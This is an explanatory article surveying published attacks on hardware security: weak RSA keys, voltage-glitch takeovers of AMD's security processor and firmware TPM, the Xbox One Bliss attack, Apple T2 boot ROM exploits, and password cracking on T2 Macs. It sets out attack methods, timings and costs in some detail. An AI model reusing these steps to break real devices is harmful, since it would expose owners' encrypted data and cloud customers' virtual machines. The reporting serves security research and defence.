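Another precaution is to avoid relying on a single key generator. Nemec and colleagues cite a proposal by Parsovs in which the card's manufacturer and its holder each contribute half of a 4,096-bit key made from four primes. A flaw in the manufacturer's library would then expose only half the key.

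### Weak keys in 2025 and 2026

The ROCA keys still in use are hard to count because most are in cards and TPMs whose public keys appear in no directory. They seem to be rare in the collections that researchers can search. *On the Security of SSH Client Signatures* describes two scans, totaling more than 31 million keys, of what developers had published on GitHub, GitLab and Launchpad. The researchers ran the original ROCA test on these keys. In January 2025 they found 139 keys generated from weak randomness, a group that appears to include ROCA keys. Industry rules for web certificates call for a ROCA check on every key, but they do not cover the keys developers use to log in. All three sites accepted some kinds of weak key. GitLab planned to warn users who upload weak RSA keys, while GitHub closed the researchers' report as out of scope.

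Other key generators have failed since. *DROIDCCT* (2026), a test of cryptography on Android phones, checked 505 million RSA keys and found 94 weak ones. Eight were corrupted keys from one chipset, and the other 86 came from one version of StrongBox, Android's system for keeping keys in separate secure hardware. Google had corrected the StrongBox flaw in 2022.

Trail of Bits' *Factoring "short-sleeve" RSA keys with polynomials* (2026) describes another batch, whose numbers contain regular blocks of zero bits. The researchers recovered 603 RSA private keys, along with 74 for the older DSA signature scheme, from keys collected in internet scans. They traced one of the two main patterns to a programming error in the file-transfer program CompleteFTP that affected keys generated between December 2016 and December 2023. Updating the program does not repair those keys, so its maker has released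 a tool that checks whether a server needs new ones.

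## How does a brief voltage drop take over AMD's security processor?

In 2021, Buhren and Krachenfels briefly lowered the supply voltage of AMD's security processor during start-up, which made it accept firmware that AMD had never signed. The voltage drop made the processor compute wrongly, whereas the chips in TPM-Fail, EUCLEAK and ROCA all computed what their designers had programmed. The attack worked on AMD's Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3 server CPUs. Two years later, their group at the Technical University of Berlin used the same fault to read out the firmware TPM in AMD's desktop and laptop CPUs.

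### Why the attack aims at a signature check

A dip in voltage can make a chip capture some values before they are correct, but the attacker cannot choose which ones. Robert Buhren and Hans Niklas Jacob, two of the researchers, use a password check as an example in slides for a conference talk on the attack. A fault during the comparison may reset the chip, lock it up, produce an error or change nothing. It helps the attacker only if it makes the chip accept a wrong password.

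Most attempts fail, so the attacker needs a target where a single success is enough. A signature check at boot is ideal because it comes down to one yes-or-no decision, which later stages rely on without checking again. A crash loses the attacker only a few seconds, because the machine has barely started. The boot ROM also performs the same steps in the same order at every start, so an attacker who has found the right moment once can aim for it again.

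AMD's security processor loads its firmware, and the RSA public key for checking it, from a flash chip on the motherboard. Anyone with access to the board can rewrite the flash, so the boot ROM first hashes the key and compares the result with a value fixed in the silicon. If they match, it uses the key to check the next stage, a small operating system that later loads the rest of the firmware.

The whole chain therefore depends on one hash comparison. An attacker can put their own public key in the flash and sign firmware with the matching private key. If a fault makes the boot ROM accept that key, every later signature is valid, and the attacker does not need to break RSA.

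### What the processor guards in a cloud server

A hypervisor, the program that runs customers' virtual machines on a cloud server, can normally read all of those machines' memory. In 2016 AMD introduced Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) to prevent this. Hardware in the memory controller encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a separate key, which the security processor keeps from the hypervisor. AMD promised that the data would be safe from "even an administrator with malicious intentions at a cloud data center".

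Researchers soon got around the encryption. Some read a virtual machine's data from the CPU's registers, which hold the values it is working on, and others had the hypervisor rearrange or overwrite encrypted memory. AMD responded with two extensions. SEV-ES encrypts the registers, and SEV-SNP checks which virtual machine owns each page of memory. Both rely on the security processor, so neither helps once an attacker controls it.

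### Finding the moment of the check

Buhren and Krachenfels began without access to the code in the boot ROM, so they watched the traffic between the security processor and the flash chip. They recorded one normal start and one with a single bit of the public key flipped. Both times, the processor read the key and then paused. After the pause, it resumed reading in the normal start but read nothing more in the other. It evidently checked the key during the pause. The amount of traffic before the pause depended only on the key's length, so the researchers could use it to time the fault.

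The researchers used a power-saving feature to cause the voltage drop. A modern CPU constantly adjusts its own supply voltage by sending commands to a regulator on the motherboard, and the regulator does not check where a command comes from. They used a small microcontroller to send it two commands, one to lower the voltage and another to restore it before it had fallen all the way.

Buhren and Krachenfels took this method from VoltPillager, an earlier attack on Intel CPUs by Chen and colleagues. VoltPillager disturbed a protected program while it was running, so a badly judged fault could crash the whole system. Buhren and Krachenfels avoided this problem by attacking the security processor at start-up, which also made the attack independent of the customer's operating system and programs.

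### A thousand attempts an hour

The microcontroller started the machine, caused the voltage drop, and monitored the flash chip. If the processor kept reading from the chip, it had accepted the false key. Otherwise, the microcontroller reset the machine and tried again. Each attempt took 3.14 seconds, or about 1,150 attempts an hour.

| Generation | CPU tested | Attempts with final settings | Successes | Success rate | Average wait at that rate |
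|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zen 1 | Epyc 7281 | 18,309 | 36 | 0.197% | 27 minutes |
| Zen 2 | Epyc 7272 | 3,467 | 6 | 0.173% | 30 minutes |
| Zen 3 | Epyc 72F3 | 4,653 | 6 | 0.129% | 41 minutes |

The last column is calculated from the success rate and the time per attempt. Buhren and Krachenfels report average waits of 13.5 minutes for Zen 1 and 46.5 minutes for Zen 3. Their Zen 1 figure is about half the value calculated from the success rate. The uneven spread of successes over time may explain part of the difference, and six successes are too few for a precise rate. Both methods give an average of less than an hour.

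If the attempts are independent, a success rate of 0.129% gives an attacker about a 77% chance of at least one success within an hour, and about 99% within three hours. The uneven spacing suggests that the attempts were not fully independent, so an unlucky attacker could wait longer.

For each new CPU, the researchers spent about 30 minutes narrowing down the timing and depth of the voltage drop by hand, then let the microcontroller try random values within that range. The first success came in under six hours on every CPU. The microcontroller cost about $30, and a device for rewriting the flash chip cost about $12.

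### Reading memory on a prepared server

The researchers describe two ways to use this control against a cloud customer. In the first, the attacker alters the server that runs the victim's virtual machine. The SEV firmware includes debugging commands that decrypt a virtual machine's memory, but only if the customer allowed debugging at launch. Buhren and Krachenfels removed that check from the firmware and ran the altered version on a Zen 2 server.

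The customer's attestation check would still succeed. The report contains a measurement of the virtual machine's initial state, which the altered firmware leaves unchanged.

An insider would have to open the server and install the microcontroller, which is small enough to fit inside the case. The server would also take longer to start. Guards and cameras make the installation harder, but the insider would need to prepare only one server and could then move victims' virtual machines onto it.

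### Using a key from another CPU

The second method needs no physical access to the cloud company's servers. The attacker buys an AMD server CPU, extracts its endorsement key at home, and uses the key to sign false reports about machines elsewhere.

In a genuine SEV-SNP attestation, the security processor produces a report containing the virtual machine's measurement and information about the server, including its firmware versions. The report can also contain 64 bytes that the virtual machine chooses, such as the hash of a public key. The security processor signs the report with its endorsement key. The customer uses the chip's ID to download a certificate for that key from AMD, verifies the signature, and compares the report's contents with what they expected.

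A valid signature proves only that someone used the endorsement key of a genuine AMD CPU. An attacker who has extracted the key can use any computer to write and sign a report containing the measurement and firmware versions the customer expects. The customer then downloads a genuine AMD certificate for the attacker's CPU, and every check succeeds. To prove they had extracted such keys, Buhren and Krachenfels signed the title of their paper with them and published the signatures, which anyone can verify with public keys from AMD's servers.

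A customer who trusts a false report may send passwords or disk keys to a server that does not protect them. An attacker can also use false reports to steal a virtual machine when it moves between servers. Under SEV-SNP, a helper called a migration agent can manage the move, and it receives a key that decrypts the virtual machine's memory. The customer is supposed to check the agent through attestation. If the customer accepts a malicious agent because of a false report, the attacker gets the key.

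In older versions of SEV, the security processors on the two servers negotiate the transfer themselves. An attacker with an extracted endorsement key can pose as the receiving server, but the key must come from the same generation of CPU as the victim's server. The cloud company's certificate authority may also have to approve the key. An administrator could request this approval through the normal procedure for adding a server.

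An attacker who has the endorsement key must also be able to start a migration or present the false report to the customer, because the key does not decrypt anything by itself. In the published scenario, the attacker is an administrator who can migrate virtual machines. But a different person can extract the key, and may do so months before it is used.

AMD and the researchers disagreed about how serious this was. According to TechRadar's *Researchers contradict AMD claims that SEV keys can't be extracted remotely*, AMD saw little real-world risk because the attack required physical access to a server. Windows Central's *AMD and researchers spar over shocking attack's real-world dangers* reports AMD's reply that this was "not a remote attack scenario". Extracting the key does require physical access, but attackers can extract it from a CPU they own and then use it remotely, so security at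 the victim's data centre does not prevent a false attestation report. Buhren and Krachenfels concluded that customers could no longer rely on SEV's attestation on any of the three generations.

### Why newer firmware does not make the key useless

In the original SEV, each CPU computes its endorsement key from a fixed secret in its fuses, so the key never changes. In 2019, Buhren, Werling and Seifert extracted these keys from Zen 1 CPUs through a firmware bug. AMD could fix the bug but could not revoke the stolen keys, so for SEV-SNP it introduced an endorsement key that depends on the firmware version.

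The new design uses a chain of hashes. Each version number from 0 to 255 has its own secret, and each secret is the hash of the one above it:

S₂₅₄ = H(S₂₅₅), S₂₅₃ = H(S₂₅₄), and so on down to S₀

The CPU computes S₂₅₅ from its fuses. To start firmware version 3, the boot ROM hashes S₂₅₅ 252 times and passes the result, S₃, to the firmware. The firmware can compute S₂ by hashing once more, but it cannot compute S₄, because nobody has a practical way to reverse the hash. An attacker who gets S₃ through a bug in version 3 therefore cannot produce the endorsement key for version 4.

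The full design has room for eight version numbers. Four cover the boot loader, the processor's trusted execution environment, the SEV firmware and the CPU's microcode, and the other four are reserved for later use. The chip computes one chain for each number, starting each chain from the result of the previous one, and computes the endorsement key from the final result.

The boot ROM reads the first version number from the header of the firmware file. AMD's signature normally prevents anyone from changing that number. But after the glitch, the boot ROM accepts the attacker's signature, so the attacker can write 255 in the header. The boot ROM then applies no hashes to the first secret, because 255 is the newest possible version.

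It passes the attacker's code the starting point for the next chain and the secret for version 254, which the design supplies so that operators can return to older firmware. With these two values, the attacker needs only one successful glitch to compute the endorsement key for every combination of versions, including versions that AMD has not written yet. The researchers did this with their CPU from Zen 3, the only one of the three generations that supports SEV-SNP.

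Insisting on the latest firmware therefore gives a customer no protection against this attacker. The customer could instead accept only chip IDs on a list of the cloud company's own CPUs, which would rule out a key from a CPU bought elsewhere. But the list would have to come from the cloud company, and SEV is meant to guard against that company's staff.

Buhren and Krachenfels propose computing the secrets from a hash of the firmware instead of its version number. The attacker's code has a different hash from AMD's, so it would receive different secrets, and any key computed from them would fail the customer's check. But every update, even one unrelated to security, would change the endorsement key, and operators could no longer roll back firmware in the way SEV-SNP allows. The researchers also suggest that the boot ROM repeat important checks and that designers add circuits to detect voltage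 glitches. AMD can make these changes only in new chips.

### Reading out the firmware TPM

*faulTPM* (Jacob, Werling and colleagues, 2023) extends the Berlin group's work to AMD's Ryzen CPUs for desktops and laptops, where the security processor also runs a firmware TPM. The firmware TPM stores its data in the motherboard's flash chip, encrypted with keys that the CPU computes from its own 128-bit secret. Anyone who has the secret and a copy of the flash can decrypt everything the TPM holds.

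AMD had tried to protect the secret even from code running on the security processor by keeping it in a part of the cryptographic hardware that software can use but not read. On Zen 2 and older CPUs, the researchers got around this by encrypting data with a 16-byte key made up of 15 bytes they knew and one byte of the secret. They tried up to 256 values for the unknown byte until the result matched, then moved on to the next byte. This takes at most 4,096 guesses for the whole secret, compared with up to 2^128 for guessing it all at once.

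AMD blocked this method in Zen 3, but an attacker can derive the TPM's storage keys without reading the secret. The first step of the derivation always uses the secret to decrypt the same fixed value. The researchers' code had the hardware perform this step and recorded the result, from which they could compute the keys.

Jacob and colleagues carried out the full attack on a Lenovo laptop with a Zen 3 CPU and on a desktop motherboard, which they tested with a Zen 3 CPU and then a Zen 2 CPU. The equipment cost about $195, and more than half of that was for probes that avoid soldering. With practice, they needed two to three hours for a new machine.

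A second attack on the same machine takes only about 15 minutes. The CPU's secret never changes, so the attacker can copy the flash again and decrypt it without another glitch. Someone could extract the secret before a laptop reaches its owner and copy the flash later, either in person or with software running on the machine.

An attacker can take over the security processor on Zen 1 and the related Zen+ CPUs without the glitch, because their boot ROM has a programming error that lets altered data in the flash take control. AMD cannot correct this error in existing chips. The researchers used it to extract the secrets. These CPUs store TPM data in a different format, which the researchers did not decode, but they expected decoding it to be routine.

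### What happens to an encrypted disk

By default, BitLocker doesn't require a PIN, and the TPM releases the disk key if the boot record is correct. Jacob and colleagues took the key directly from the decrypted TPM data and unlocked the disk.

Adding a PIN helps only if the software uses it to encrypt the disk key. BitLocker does this, so the attacker still has to guess the PIN. But the TPM no longer limits guesses, and a graphics card can test about 1,000 a second. By comparison, a discrete TPM that has locked after repeated failures allows one guess every ten minutes.

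| PIN or password | With the firmware TPM broken | With a working discrete TPM |
|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | 0.5 seconds | 3.5 days |
| 10 digits | 33 seconds | 7.3 months |
| 10 characters | 34 minutes | 41 years |
| 20 characters | 2.1 years | 1.3 million years |

These estimates assume that people choose predictable PINs and passwords. A random ten-digit PIN would take up to 116 days to find at 1,000 guesses a second, instead of 33 seconds.

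Another program, systemd-cryptenroll for Linux, used the TPM to check the PIN but did not include the PIN in the encryption. Jacob and colleagues found from its code that an attacker with the TPM data would not have to guess the PIN. On an affected computer, this setup protects a disk less well than a good passphrase alone. The researchers suggested adding the PIN to the encryption, and the maintainers responded quickly to discuss a fix.

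Jacob and colleagues recommend a discrete TPM for keys that must never leave the TPM, because they knew of no attack that had extracted all the data from one. However, they consider the firmware TPM safer for BitLocker without a PIN. A discrete TPM sends the disk key over an exposed line on the motherboard, and recording it there is easier than glitching a CPU.

An attacker needs the victim's own CPU to unlock a particular disk, but any genuine key may be enough to fake attestation. An extracted SEV key lets an attacker imitate a protected server. An endorsement key from the attacker's own Ryzen computer should similarly let them imitate a real TPM, though Jacob and colleagues did not test this.

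### Two glitches on an Xbox One

The 2021 attack required one fault in one check. Microsoft's original Xbox One, released in 2013 with a custom AMD chip, was better defended. Its games, operating system and firmware had separate protections, and new versions used new keys, so breaking one version did not expose the next. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the summary of a conference talk by security researcher Markus Gaasedelen, identifies the security processor's boot ROM as the only critical code these measures did not cover.

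Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* describes how Microsoft protected that code. The boot ROM contained only about 19 kilobytes of code, which left little room for bugs. It checked two signatures on the next stage. Random pauses during each start made it harder for an attacker to time a fault. A memory protection unit, a circuit that controls which parts of memory the processor may read, change or run as code, limited the damage from any single error.

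Gaasedelen's attack, called Bliss, used two voltage glitches during a single boot. The first made the processor skip the code that sets up the memory protection unit. The second came while the processor was copying the header of the next boot stage from flash, and made it treat part of the copied data as the address of its next instruction. The processor jumped to code that Gaasedelen had placed in the header and ran it because memory protection was off.

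The second signature did not help, because the attacker's code was running before the processor checked either one. To get past the random pauses, Gaasedelen tracked the boot ROM's progress by monitoring the chip's power use and its traffic with the flash memory.

Each glitch worked about 1% of the time, so both worked in about one start in 10,000. The glitch on AMD's servers worked roughly once in 500 to 800 attempts. If each Xbox attempt also took about three seconds, 10,000 would take just under nine hours. Finding suitable settings took far longer, with tuning runs that reached millions of attempts. Microsoft's precautions made the attack much more laborious, but an owner who can leave the console running can keep trying with almost no extra effort.

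*Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (Schneier, 2026) reports Gaasedelen's conclusion that the flaw cannot be patched because it is in the boot ROM. The attack also gives access to the security processor, so an attacker can decrypt the console's games and firmware.

Bliss is also relevant to the proposal to compute SEV's endorsement key from a hash of the firmware. That design would protect the key from the 2021 glitch only if the boot ROM computed the hash correctly. An attacker who could cause a second fault during the same boot might be able to interfere with the hash computation too.

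### AMD's position on physical attacks

AMD classified the firmware TPM attack as a high-severity vulnerability, CVE-2023-20589. AMD's August 2023 bulletin, *fTPM Voltage Fault Injection*, lists affected Ryzen, Threadripper and Athlon processors from the first three Zen generations. Some have names that suggest a newer design, such as the Ryzen 7020 and 7030 series for laptops.

The bulletin offers no firmware update for these processors. AMD says that "physical attacks are not part of the threat protection model" for them and that each attack requires prolonged access to an individual machine. AMD believes some computers with a separate security controller could block the attack, and asks computer makers to investigate. It does not describe how, but such a controller could perhaps detect the altered flash before letting the CPU start.

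A chipmaker can reasonably decide that ordinary CPUs do not have to withstand someone who opens the computer, since the protection adds cost and most buyers never face such an attack. But other companies use these CPUs in products that assume more protection. Microsoft designed BitLocker to protect lost and stolen computers, and its documentation covers attacks by a determined thief who opens the case and solders. A buyer who reads only that documentation would not learn that AMD excludes such attacks from its threat model.

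AMD advertised SEV as protection against malicious cloud administrators but excludes physical attacks from its scope, even though some data centre staff can open the servers.

AMD does sometimes fix problems it considers outside its responsibility. Its bulletin *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* covers another attack that requires physical access and could let an attacker run code on the security processor. AMD says SEV-SNP is not designed to resist this attack, but it still released updates on 2 December 2025 for several lines of server CPUs, including the Epyc 7003 and 8004 series. The bulletin's summary does not mention voltage. The updates cannot have removed the boot ROM weakness that Buhren and Krachenfels used.

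### Zen 4 and Zen 5

Researchers reported a similar attack on Zen 4 in "Code Execution on Zen 4 PSP using Voltage Fault Injection", and AMD published a bulletin about it on 12 August 2025. PSP, for Platform Security Processor, is the older name of AMD's security processor. *Physical Attacks Leading to Bypass of ASP Boot ROM Secure Boot* (2025), an entry in the Vulners vulnerability database, states that the attack could make faulTPM possible on Zen 4 and bypass AMD's check on a computer's boot firmware. AMD again considered the attack outside its threat model.

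The report covers one desktop processor, the Ryzen 8600G, according to Vulners' copy of the bulletin's opening. The bulletin does not show that anyone has extracted an endorsement key from a Zen 4 server CPU this way. But the glitch worked on earlier generations of both Ryzen and Epyc processors, so Zen 4 servers may well have the same weakness.

On the same day, AMD published a notice titled "Voltage Fault Injection on SEV Virtual Machines". AMD's index of security notices, *Security is a Priority*, classes it as a brief. Briefs can cover research that AMD believes does not affect its products, so the title alone does not show that the attack succeeded.

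AMD's index lists no notice up to June 2026 whose title mentions a voltage glitch on Zen 5. This is weak evidence that Zen 5 resists the attack, because researchers may not have tried it or published their results, and the index would not necessarily include a failed attempt.

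## Why could Apple not repair the flaw in its T2 chip?

Apple could not repair the flaw in its T2 chip because the programming mistake is in the boot ROM, whose code is permanently set in the silicon at the factory. Every Mac with a T2 will have the mistake for as long as it runs. An attacker needs only a USB connection and some software to exploit it, whereas the Berlin researchers had to disturb AMD's security processor electrically before its boot ROM would accept their code.

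### What the T2 did in a Mac

Apple put the T2 in sixteen models of Intel Mac, from the iMac Pro to the 27-inch iMac of 2020. In *Secure Boot in the Era of the T2*, written before anyone had broken the chip, Davidov calls it "a highly privileged iPhone soldered to the motherboard".

The T2 starts before the Intel processor and determines what that processor runs. According to Apple's *Boot process for an Intel-based Mac*, the T2's boot ROM checks a boot loader named iBoot, iBoot checks the T2's own operating system, and that system checks the Mac's boot firmware. The T2 then places the firmware in its own memory, and the Intel processor reads it from there. After that, the firmware checks the macOS boot loader. Anyone who controls the T2 can therefore change the first instructions the Intel processor runs.

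The T2 also encrypts the Mac's internal storage, using an encryption engine between the flash storage and main memory. The engine's keys depend on a secret number unique to each chip. Apple fuses this number into the Secure Enclave, a security processor inside the T2 with its own boot ROM and operating system, sepOS (Apple, 2018). Software can use the number through the enclave's hardware but cannot read it. If the owner turns on FileVault, Apple's disk encryption setting, decryption also requires the owner's password.

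Davidov considered the T2 a clear improvement on earlier Macs but thought that "it does too much". The chip also handled audio and, in laptops, the keyboard, and it shared a lot of code with the iPhone. He would have preferred a much simpler chip for secure boot and warned that an iPhone vulnerability could also affect the T2.

### A mistake in the recovery mode

The T2 is based on the A10, the chip in the iPhone 7. The copyright notice in the T2's boot ROM is dated 2007 to 2016, according to The iPhone Wiki's *T8012*, so the code was already old when the first T2 Macs went on sale.

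If the boot ROM cannot load the next stage, perhaps because an update failed halfway, the chip enters Device Firmware Update (DFU) mode and waits for another computer to send new software over USB. This mode has to work even when everything in flash storage is damaged, so its code is in the boot ROM. The boot ROM therefore contains a USB driver, which has to process data from an unknown computer before any other protection is running.

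On 27 September 2019, a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an exploit for a mistake in that code. It worked on Apple's A5 to A11 chips, which include those in every iPhone from the 4S to the X. In their notice for the disclosure centre CERT/CC, Hatleback, Dormann and Manion classify the mistake as a use-after-free.

A program requests blocks of memory and frees them when it has finished with them. In a use-after-free, the program frees a block but keeps its address and later uses the block again. By then the block may contain something else. If an attacker can choose what it contains, the program will use the attacker's data in place of its own, and if it reads the address of its next instruction from that block, the attacker can choose what runs next.

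DFU mode normally accepts only software that Apple has signed. The signature check does not stop checkm8, because the attacker takes control through the code that receives the data.

Control of DFU mode also gives access to Apple's debugging tools. Apple switches these off on production devices, but a special file signed by Apple can switch them on, which Apple calls demoting the device. Rick Mark, a member of the group that adapted checkm8 to the T2, called this a "skeleton key" in 9to5Mac's *T2 exploit team demos a cable that hacks Mac without user intervention* (2020). With checkm8, anyone with physical access to the Mac can demote the device without Apple's signature. One of the Mac's ordinary USB-C ports carries the debugging lines of both the T2 and the Intel processor.

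Apple had planned for misuse of this mode. According to Trail of Bits' *Tethered jailbreaks are back*, written on the day checkm8 appeared, demoting a device forces the Secure Enclave to change the key it combines with the passcode, which makes the user's data permanently unreadable to both the attacker and the owner.

Other manufacturers have made similar mistakes in the same place. Temkin's *Vulnerability Disclosure* describes a flaw in the USB recovery mode of Nvidia's Tegra chips that gives an attacker control before the chip locks anything, including the secrets in its fuses. fredericb.info's *amlogic-usbdl* (2021) reports a critical bug in the USB code of the Exynos boot ROM and a similar one later found in Amlogic's by the same method.

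### Unchangeable code and its price

To correct the T2's boot ROM, Apple would have to make new masks, the templates a factory uses to print a chip's circuits. The new chips would not fix Macs already sold. Hatleback and colleagues say that replacing the device is the only certain remedy.

Apple could have made the boot ROM updatable, but then it would have needed other code to check which updates to accept. An attacker who could change that code could approve any update, so that code would have to be unchangeable. A manufacturer can therefore reduce the amount of unchangeable code but cannot eliminate it.

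Apple could probably have put less code in the T2's unchangeable boot ROM. A boot ROM that only loads the next stage from flash and checks its signature handles far less outside input than one with a USB driver. The recovery code could then sit in a protected area of flash, where Apple could correct it. But if that area were damaged, the device would be scrap, and Apple sells enough devices for this to happen regularly.

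Fixed code helps after a break-in because the attacker cannot change it either. The next time the chip restarts, the original boot ROM runs and checks the next stage as usual. Microsoft kept the boot ROM in the Xbox One very small, and nobody is known to have broken it without a voltage glitch. Apple's record is also fairly good, since Trail of Bits found no public boot ROM exploit for the iPhone between 2010 and 2019.

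### How blackbird reached the Secure Enclave

checkm8 gives an attacker the T2's main processor but not the Secure Enclave, which checks its own software separately. Apple could also still update sepOS to limit the damage. According to ironPeak's *Crouching T2, Hidden Danger* (2020), a post by a Belgian security firm, the T2 normally stops with a fatal error if something asks it to decrypt data in DFU mode.

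A second flaw, called blackbird, gets around this check because it is in the enclave's own boot ROM. The Chinese research group Pangu presented it at a conference in July 2020. The researcher littlelailo, who had found it independently, explained it a few weeks later in *Prove that I had blackbird :)* (2020).

The enclave has no memory of its own large enough for sepOS, so the main processor sets aside a region of memory for it at start-up. The main processor writes the region's boundaries into registers that both processors can read. The enclave's boot ROM checks these boundaries before it loads sepOS, because if they were wrong, the main processor could later write into the enclave's memory.

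The check fails because the enclave can miscalculate the addresses it reads from the registers. To save space, the registers hold each address divided by 4,096, so a boundary at 16,777,216 is stored as 4,096. The enclave multiplies the stored value by 4,096 to recover the address, but its processor is 32-bit and loses any bits worth 2^32 or more.

If an attacker adds 2^20 to the stored value, it becomes 1,052,672. Multiplied by 4,096, this gives 2^32 + 16,777,216. The enclave drops the 2^32, gets the expected address and continues running. The memory controller, which enforces the boundary, keeps the whole number and protects a region four gigabytes higher, leaving the enclave's real memory open to the main processor.

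An attacker has to control the main processor first, since blackbird works only while the enclave is running its boot ROM. The T2 also encrypts the enclave's memory with a new random key at every start. The iPhone Wiki's *blackbird Exploit* explains that an attacker can record encrypted blocks and put them back later, but only until the next restart, and needs a genuine copy of sepOS each time. Apple (2026) lists defences against this kind of replay from the A11 onwards, but the T2 doesn't have them.

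### From an iPhone exploit to a Mac cable

Within two weeks of checkm8's release, Mark suggested that it might affect the T2. In December 2019 he noticed that the T2's boot ROM had the same version number as a vulnerable iPhone's. The following March the group, which called itself Team t8012 after Apple's internal name for the chip, read out the boot ROM. A contributor also began adding T2 support to checkra1n, a tool for removing Apple's restrictions from iPhones.

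After Pangu's talk, Luca Todesco of the checkra1n team posted a photograph of a T2 Mac running blackbird, with the result shown on the strip display above the keyboard, as iDownloadBlog's *Luca Todesco teases SEPROM code execution with checkra1n* reports. On 21 September 2020, the team released checkra1n 0.11.0, the first version to support the T2. It let anyone with a second computer and a cable run unsigned code on the chip.

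Putting a Mac laptop into DFU mode by hand is conspicuous because the user has to shut it down, connect the cable, and hold the power button and three other keys for three seconds. In October, Team t8012 showed that a device plugged into the USB-C port could do this by itself, so a victim would only have to plug in a malicious charger. iDownloadBlog's *Security researchers demonstrate ‘PlugNPwn’ attack on T2-equipped Mac* attributes this ability to messages in USB Power Delivery, the protocol that chargers and laptops use to agree on a voltage.

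9to5Mac wrote that a chip in the cable carried out the whole attack, but TechRadar's *Mac chips have another major security flaw* quotes the team describing a device "about the size of a power charger".

### What the researchers showed and what others claimed

Most news reports in October 2020 drew on ironPeak's post. Niels Hofmans, who wrote it, had not done the research, and MacRumors later corrected its story, *Apple's T2 Chip Has Unpatchable Security Flaw, Claims Researcher*, to call him an industry consultant who had analysed the impact. Some of ironPeak's claims had good evidence and others had none.

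| Claim | Evidence by mid-October 2020 |
|---|---|
| Attackers can run their own code on the T2 | A public tool, and a video of a Mac starting with an altered Apple logo |
| A device in the USB-C port can force DFU mode | A video by Team t8012 |
| The T2 can record what the owner types | Team t8012's written account; 9to5Mac said a demonstration was still in preparation |
| Thieves can bypass Activation Lock, which ties a stolen device to its owner | ironPeak's statement |
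| Attackers can guess the FileVault password by trying many | ironPeak's statement, with no method or speed |
| Attackers' code survives a restart of the T2 | None, and ironPeak did not claim it |

ironPeak also put the main flaw in the wrong place. It wrote that sepOS was vulnerable and treated sepOS and the boot ROM as the same read-only code, which MacRumors repeated. sepOS is ordinary updatable software. If the flaw had been there, Apple could have repaired it.

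The keystroke claim is very plausible even without a demonstration, since the keyboard in these laptops connects directly to the T2 and an attacker who controls the chip can read what is typed. An attacker who cannot decrypt the disk might therefore get in later by waiting for the owner to type the password. Mark told 9to5Mac that he suspected states were already using the attack, but he gave no evidence.

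### Restarts and restores

How long an attacker's changes last depends on which processor restarts. Davidov found that the T2 does not reload the Mac's boot firmware each time the Intel processor restarts, so an altered copy stays in use. ironPeak adds that the T2 keeps running when the Mac is shut down. Turning the Mac off and on again may therefore start it with the attacker's firmware.

When the T2 itself restarts, though, its boot ROM checks everything again. Will Strafach, a security researcher quoted in *The Mac’s T2 chip is vulnerable…but how vulnerable?* (Moren, 2020), agreed that attackers could run code on the T2 and change some settings files in its storage. But he saw no evidence that unauthorised code could survive "a full and proper reboot". An attacker could get around this by repeating the attack at each start, for instance from a charger that stays plugged in.

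Owners who suspect tampering can put the T2 into DFU mode and reinstall its software from another Mac. Apple's *Protecting keys in alternate boot modes* states that this leaves only unmodified, Apple-signed code on the device, but the Mac is just as easy to attack afterwards. Checking for tampering is harder than restoring the software. Davidov thought that malicious code with enough control of the T2 would probably be impossible to detect, and Mark later wanted Apple to publish a tool to look for signs of checkm8.

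### Reading an encrypted disk

With FileVault off, the T2 encrypts the disk using only keys inside the chip and decrypts it for whatever software it trusts. This protects the data on storage chips that someone has removed from the Mac, but not the data on a Mac whose T2 an attacker controls. Passware, which sells password-recovery software to investigators, says its product gets the disk key from such Macs immediately.

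If FileVault is on, the attacker still needs the password. Hatleback and colleagues wrote that checkm8 gives no access to data the Secure Enclave protects unless the attacker has the PIN or fingerprint. That is true of checkm8 alone, but the protection also depends on the enclave limiting the number of guesses. On the T2, the enclave stores its secrets in a simple memory chip that cannot count attempts, so software that takes over the enclave can presumably ignore the limit.

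In early 2022, Passware began selling a tool that ignores the T2's limit on password guesses. 9to5Mac's *T2 Mac security vulnerability means passwords can now be cracked* reports that the tool makes about 15 guesses a second. Passware has not published its method, so outsiders can't be certain that it uses checkm8 and blackbird, though they are the obvious candidates. The company sells the tool only to governments and to companies that can justify needing it.

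The tool is slow because every guess has to go through the target Mac's T2, the only chip that holds the fused secret. On a disk from a Mac without a T2, Passware tries about 80,500 passwords a second with one graphics card, more than 5,000 times as many as with a T2.

| Passwords to try | At 15 guesses a second | At 80,500 a second |
|---|---|---|
| Passware's list of 550,000 common passwords | 10 hours | 7 seconds |
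| Passware's list of 10 billion passwords | 21 years | 35 hours |
| All combinations of six lower-case letters | 8 months | 1 hour |
| All combinations of ten lower-case letters | 300,000 years | 56 years |

9to5Mac says that a typical six-character password takes around ten hours to crack, but this holds only if the password is on the short list. Even with both boot ROMs broken, the fused secret protects an owner with a long, unpredictable password. ironPeak was right that attackers could guess FileVault passwords, but its 2020 warning showed no evidence and did not mention how much the T2 would slow them down.

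### Apple's silence and its later chips

Hofmans wrote to Apple on 18 August 2020 and sent four reminders in September, copying its chief executive, Tim Cook, on the last. He got no answer. Moren and 9to5Mac also asked for comment, and neither reported a reply.

Apple had already removed the checkm8 flaw from the A12, which it introduced in 2018, a year before the exploit became public. It may have found the mistake or just rewritten the code, but it kept building Macs with the older design. Mark counted six new Mac models between the publication of checkm8 and October 2020.

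The later chips also limit what an attacker can do after breaking the main boot ROM. From the A12 onwards, the boot ROM sets a hardware flag when the device enters DFU mode, and nothing can clear the flag until the chip restarts. The enclave's own boot ROM then blocks the keys that depend on the user's passcode. Wccftech's *4 New Security Features For Apple A12 And S4* explains that before the A12, the enclave's operating system blocked these keys. Blackbird attacks the enclave at a level below that operating system.

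Since the A10, Apple's chips have been able to compute certain keys from both the fused secret and a hash of sepOS, so that altered software gets different keys. This resembles the repair that Buhren and Krachenfels proposed for AMD, and it has the same weakness. On the A10 and T2, the enclave's boot ROM supplies the hash, so an attacker who controls the boot ROM could supply the hash of the genuine sepOS. The A13 added a defence against this by having a separate circuit, the Boot Monitor, compute the hash.

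Devices first released from autumn 2020 also keep the count of password guesses in a separate chip, which erases the secret needed for decryption after too many failures, so taking over the enclave no longer removes the limit on guesses. The first Macs with Apple's own M1 processor, which replaced both the Intel processor and the T2, have this chip and the Boot Monitor. When Passware described its T2 tool, it said no forensic product could yet handle the M1, M2 or M3.

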